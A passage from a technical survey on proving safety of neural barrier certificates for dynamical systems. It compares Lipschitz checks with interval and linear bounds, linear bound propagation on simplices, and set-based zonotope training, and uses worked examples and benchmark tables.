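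The sample counts leave out some of the work, because their program fills a band by drawing points from a larger region and discarding those outside the band. The time therefore rose with the number of bands. They report no time for the check with one band, so the experiment does not show how much computation the method saves overall. As described earlier, discarding points can also leave states near an edge uncovered, and this can now happen at the border of each band. The splitting algorithm avoids both difficulties because its cells cover X by construction.

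### Bounds that use the formula

A Lipschitz check uses a single value of q in each cell and assumes the worst possible change around it. If the certificate, controller and dynamics have known formulas, a computer can bound q over the whole cell directly. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, distinguish two forms of bound. An interval relaxation bounds a function above and below by two numbers throughout the cell, while a linear relaxation uses two linear functions. With either form, the condition holds throughout the cell if the upper bound on q is at most zero everywhere in it.

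On the cell from 0.8 to 1 in the worked example, the next state increases with x, so V(f(x)) is at most f(1)² = 0.590, while V(x) is at least 0.8² = 0.64. Hence q is at most −0.050 on the whole cell, and this bound needs no Lipschitz constant. Continuing inwards with this interval arithmetic takes 36 cells for both sides. Using local Lipschitz constants found by adding slopes takes about as many, because both methods treat V(f(x)) and V(x) as if they changed independently.

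Linear bounds keep most of the cancellation between the two terms. On a cell from a to b with half-width h, V(f(x)) curves upwards, so it lies below the straight line through its values at the two ends. The function x² lies above its tangent at the centre. Subtracting the tangent from the line gives a linear upper bound on q, which equals q(a) + h² at a and q(b) + h² at b. A linear function is largest at one of the ends, so the cell passes if both values are negative. On the cell from 0.455 to 1, for example, h² is 0.0743 and q(a) is −0.0768, so the bound is negative at a.

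| Method, with excluded radius 0.02 | Cells |
|---|---|
| Uniform grid, L = 3.6 | 24,500 |
| Local slack, L = 3.6 | about 490 |
| Local slack and local constants, adding slopes | 40 |
| Interval bounds | 36 |
| Local slack and exact local constants | 12 |
| Linear bounds | 10 |

For a smooth function, the error of a linear bound shrinks in proportion to h², while the allowance in a Lipschitz check shrinks only in proportion to h. The bound on the second derivative in the previous section gave the same advantage, but it required a separate constant, which a linear bound does not need. At a kink, such as the point where a rectified linear unit switches on, the linear bound's error shrinks only in proportion to the cell's width.

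The two-unit network from the discussion of Lipschitz constants shows how these bounds compare for a neural certificate. The network's value is 4 at the centre of the box where x₁ is within 0.1 of 1 and x₂ is within 0.1 of 2.

| Method, in the maximum norm | Range of the network's output |
|---|---|
| Product of layer norms, 15 | 2.5 to 5.5 |
| Interval bounds | 3.1 to 4.9 |
| Exact global Lipschitz constant, 5 | 3.5 to 4.5 |
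| Linear bounds | 3.7 to 4.3 |

The network is linear on this box, so the linear bounds are exact. The interval bounds are looser than the bound from the exact global Lipschitz constant, because they lose the signs of the weights at each layer. So intervals are not always tighter than a Lipschitz ball, but for a large network the exact constant is rarely available, and the product of norms is usually much looser.

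Mathiesen and colleagues judge that Lipschitz checks scale to large networks but are generally very conservative. The exact solvers they compare handle only networks with two or three hidden layers of 20 to 30 units. They instead use linear bounds and split the cells where the gap between the upper and lower bounds is large. Their systems have random disturbances, so the certificate bounds the probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps. For a vehicle model, they trained a barrier function with three hidden layers of 128 units and proved a probability of at least 87 per cent. Polynomial barrier functions gave a lower bound of 0 per cent or exceeded the available computing resources.

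### Linear bounds in continuous time

In continuous time, the barrier condition contains the gradient of the network multiplied by the velocity of the system. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) extends linear bounds to this product. The method divides the state space into simplices, which are triangles in the plane, and on each simplex it

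- bounds the network and its gradient by linear functions, working through the layers
- replaces the dynamics by their linear approximation at the simplex's centre, plus a bound on the error from the second derivatives
- combines the two by a relaxation of products.

The relaxation works as follows. If u ≥ u₀ and v ≥ v₀ on the simplex, then (u − u₀)(v − v₀) ≥ 0, and so

uv ≥ u₀v + v₀u − u₀v₀.

The right side is linear in u and v, so the product has a linear lower bound too. A linear function on a simplex takes its extreme values at the corners, so the final check only has to evaluate the bounds there. If the bounds prove the condition, the method accepts the simplex. If the opposite bounds prove a violation, it stops with a counterexample. Otherwise it cuts the simplex in two across its longest edge. A graphics processor can process many simplices at once.

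The experiments use networks with smooth tanh units on six systems with two to four state variables. The baseline is dReal, the interval-based solver mentioned earlier, run on the same networks.

| Units per layer | Simplices examined | Time | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 seconds | 635 seconds |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 seconds | 1,820 seconds |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 seconds | timed out |
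| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 seconds | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 seconds | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 36 minutes | not applicable |

In the two cases where both methods finished, linear bounds were more than 300 times faster. The method proved the condition on the whole state space in all six cases. It refined most where the condition or the barrier function was close to zero, as the worked example suggests. The last row is probably the cart-pole (a cart that balances a pole), the only system with four state variables.

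The formula the method checks allows the certified set to reach the edge of the state space. In the cart-pole test, only the cart's position determines whether a state is unsafe, but the state space also limits the pole's angle to 30 degrees either way. If the certified set reaches that limit, a complete safety proof must also show that the available inputs can keep the pole within it.

### Training on whole sets

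Dawson and colleagues object that a Lipschitz check does little to guide training because it runs only afterward. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) include bounds on whole sets in the training loss.

They represent sets by zonotopes. A zonotope consists of a centre plus all combinations of a list of vectors with coefficients between −1 and 1, so a box is a simple case. A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. At a nonlinear layer, the method computes a zonotope that contains every possible output. The loss has a term for each barrier condition in continuous time:

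- On the unsafe set, it penalises the lower bound on B until that bound is positive.
- On the initial set, it penalises the upper bound on B until that bound is at most zero.
- On the states where B = 0, it penalises the upper bound on the rate of change of B until that bound is negative.

For the last term, the method has to find the states where B = 0, which change whenever the weights change. In every training round, it splits the state space into zonotopes and discards those on which its bounds on B exclude zero. The remaining zonotopes together contain every state where B = 0. When the total loss is exactly zero, all three conditions hold at every state they apply to, so no separate verification is necessary.

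Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested 13 systems with two to nine state variables, starting ten times from random weights. They compared the method with FOSSIL, which alternates between training a network and checking it with a solver; SynNBC, which also alternates training and checking; and PRoTECT, which searches for polynomial barrier functions. The table shows average times in seconds for some of the systems, with success rates below 100 per cent in brackets.

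| System | State variables | Set-based training | FOSSIL | PRoTECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | 19.0 | 0.1 | unsupported |
| Lyapunov | 3 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 16.9 |
| Peruffo | 4 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 0.8 |
| Peruffo | 6 | 3.1 | 12.2 (70) | 7.7 |
| Peruffo | 8 | 1.0 | 47.7 (80) | 67.8 |
| Ratschan | 9 | 1.1 | 1.6 | unsupported |

Set-based training succeeded in every run and was faster than FOSSIL on nine of the 13 systems, even though FOSSIL ran on a more powerful processor. FOSSIL was 190 times faster on the Exponential system. The perfect success rate depended on choosing the network and the amount of splitting separately for each system. In further tests on three of the systems, some settings never produced a certificate.

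The four Ratschan systems are easier than their size suggests. In each, the first variable grows at a rate of at least 0.97 and the state space is only 0.6 wide in that direction, so every trajectory leaves the state space within about 0.62 time units. The certificate does not cover what happens afterwards.

### What the methods share, and where Lipschitz constants remain necessary

Like the covering argument, these methods are sound up to rounding error, with no violation probability or confidence level, and they may fail to recognise a valid certificate whose slack is too small for their bounds. A whole-cell bound relies on explicit formulas for the certificate, the controller and the dynamics, and derives everything else from them, whereas a Lipschitz check relies on a constant L.

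A Lipschitz constant is still needed where such formulas are missing, as with measurements from a machine, a simulator that an engineer can run but not inspect, or a controller whose output comes from a complicated optimisation. The 2025 method therefore uses local Lipschitz constants for dynamics that have no elementary formula.

Even then, only the unknown part needs a Lipschitz constant. Suppose that in the worked example we know V(x) = x² and can observe the next state from any chosen x, but know about f only that L_f = 0.8. For a cell with centre c > 0 and half-width h, every next state lies within 0.8h of the observed f(c). So V at the next state is at most (f(c) + 0.8h)², and V on the cell is at least (c − h)². The cell passes if

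f(c) + 0.8h < c − h.

Since f(c) is at most 0.8c, any half-width below c/9 is small enough. With the observed values of f(c), 36 cells cover both sides, compared with 24,500 for the uniform grid with L = 3.6, but the proof still depends entirely on L_f. For a neural certificate, linear bounds over the ball of possible next states would replace the two squares.

### More state variables

With local refinement alone, the number of samples still grows exponentially with the number of variables. If every sample has the same small slack, as in the lower bound of the previous section, no part of the domain allows wider cells. If the slack grows steadily away from the edge of the certified set, most samples lie in a thin layer along that edge. Their number then grows roughly like 1/εⁿ⁻¹ instead of 1/εⁿ, where ε is the cell radius at the edge. The exponent falls from 2 to 1 in the plane, which is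 a large saving, but only from 12 to 11 with twelve variables.

Whole-cell bounds can do better, because the lower bound applies only to methods that know nothing beyond L and the sampled values. Consider n variables with x⁺ = 0.8x, V(x) = x₁² + … + xₙ², and the cube from −1 to 1. The condition function simplifies to

q(x) = −0.36(x₁² + … + xₙ²).

If we exclude the small cube in which every variable is below 0.02 in absolute value, every remaining state has some variable that is at least 0.02 or at most −0.02. So 2n boxes cover the rest of the domain, each with one variable between 0.02 and 1, or between −1 and −0.02, and the others unrestricted. On each box, interval arithmetic gives q ≤ −0.36 × 0.0004 = −0.000144. For twelve variables, checking 24 boxes proves the condition outside the cube.

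When the same function is written as V(f(x)) − V(x), interval arithmetic bounds it above by the sum of the terms 0.64M_k² − m_k² on a cell where |x_k| lies between m_k and M_k. The sum can be negative only if at least one term is, which requires M_k < 1.25m_k for that variable. Since M_k is at most 1, the cell is less than 0.2 wide along that axis. If the cells are cubes, covering the domain takes at least 10ⁿ of them, or a trillion for twelve variables. The system and the certificate are the same as before, so the difference in the number of cells comes entirely from the form of the expression and the shape of the cells.

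The fast results for six to nine variables in set-based training also relied on a simple setup. Kranzlmüller and colleagues used a network with a single linear layer, which makes B a linear function, and split the state space along only two of the variables. A linear function takes its largest value over a box at a corner determined by the signs of its coefficients, so checking the sign of B takes one calculation for the initial set and one for the unsafe set, however many variables there are. If the dynamics are also linear, so is the rate of change of B. Their analysis shows that the time for one training round grows in proportion to the number of zonotopes, but it gives no bound on how many zonotopes a nonlinear certificate in nine dimensions would need. In their tests, nonlinear dynamics with two or three variables already required deeper networks and finer splitting.

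For general neural certificates, Leino's observation that a closely related question about ReLU networks is NP-complete makes an efficient method for all cases unlikely.
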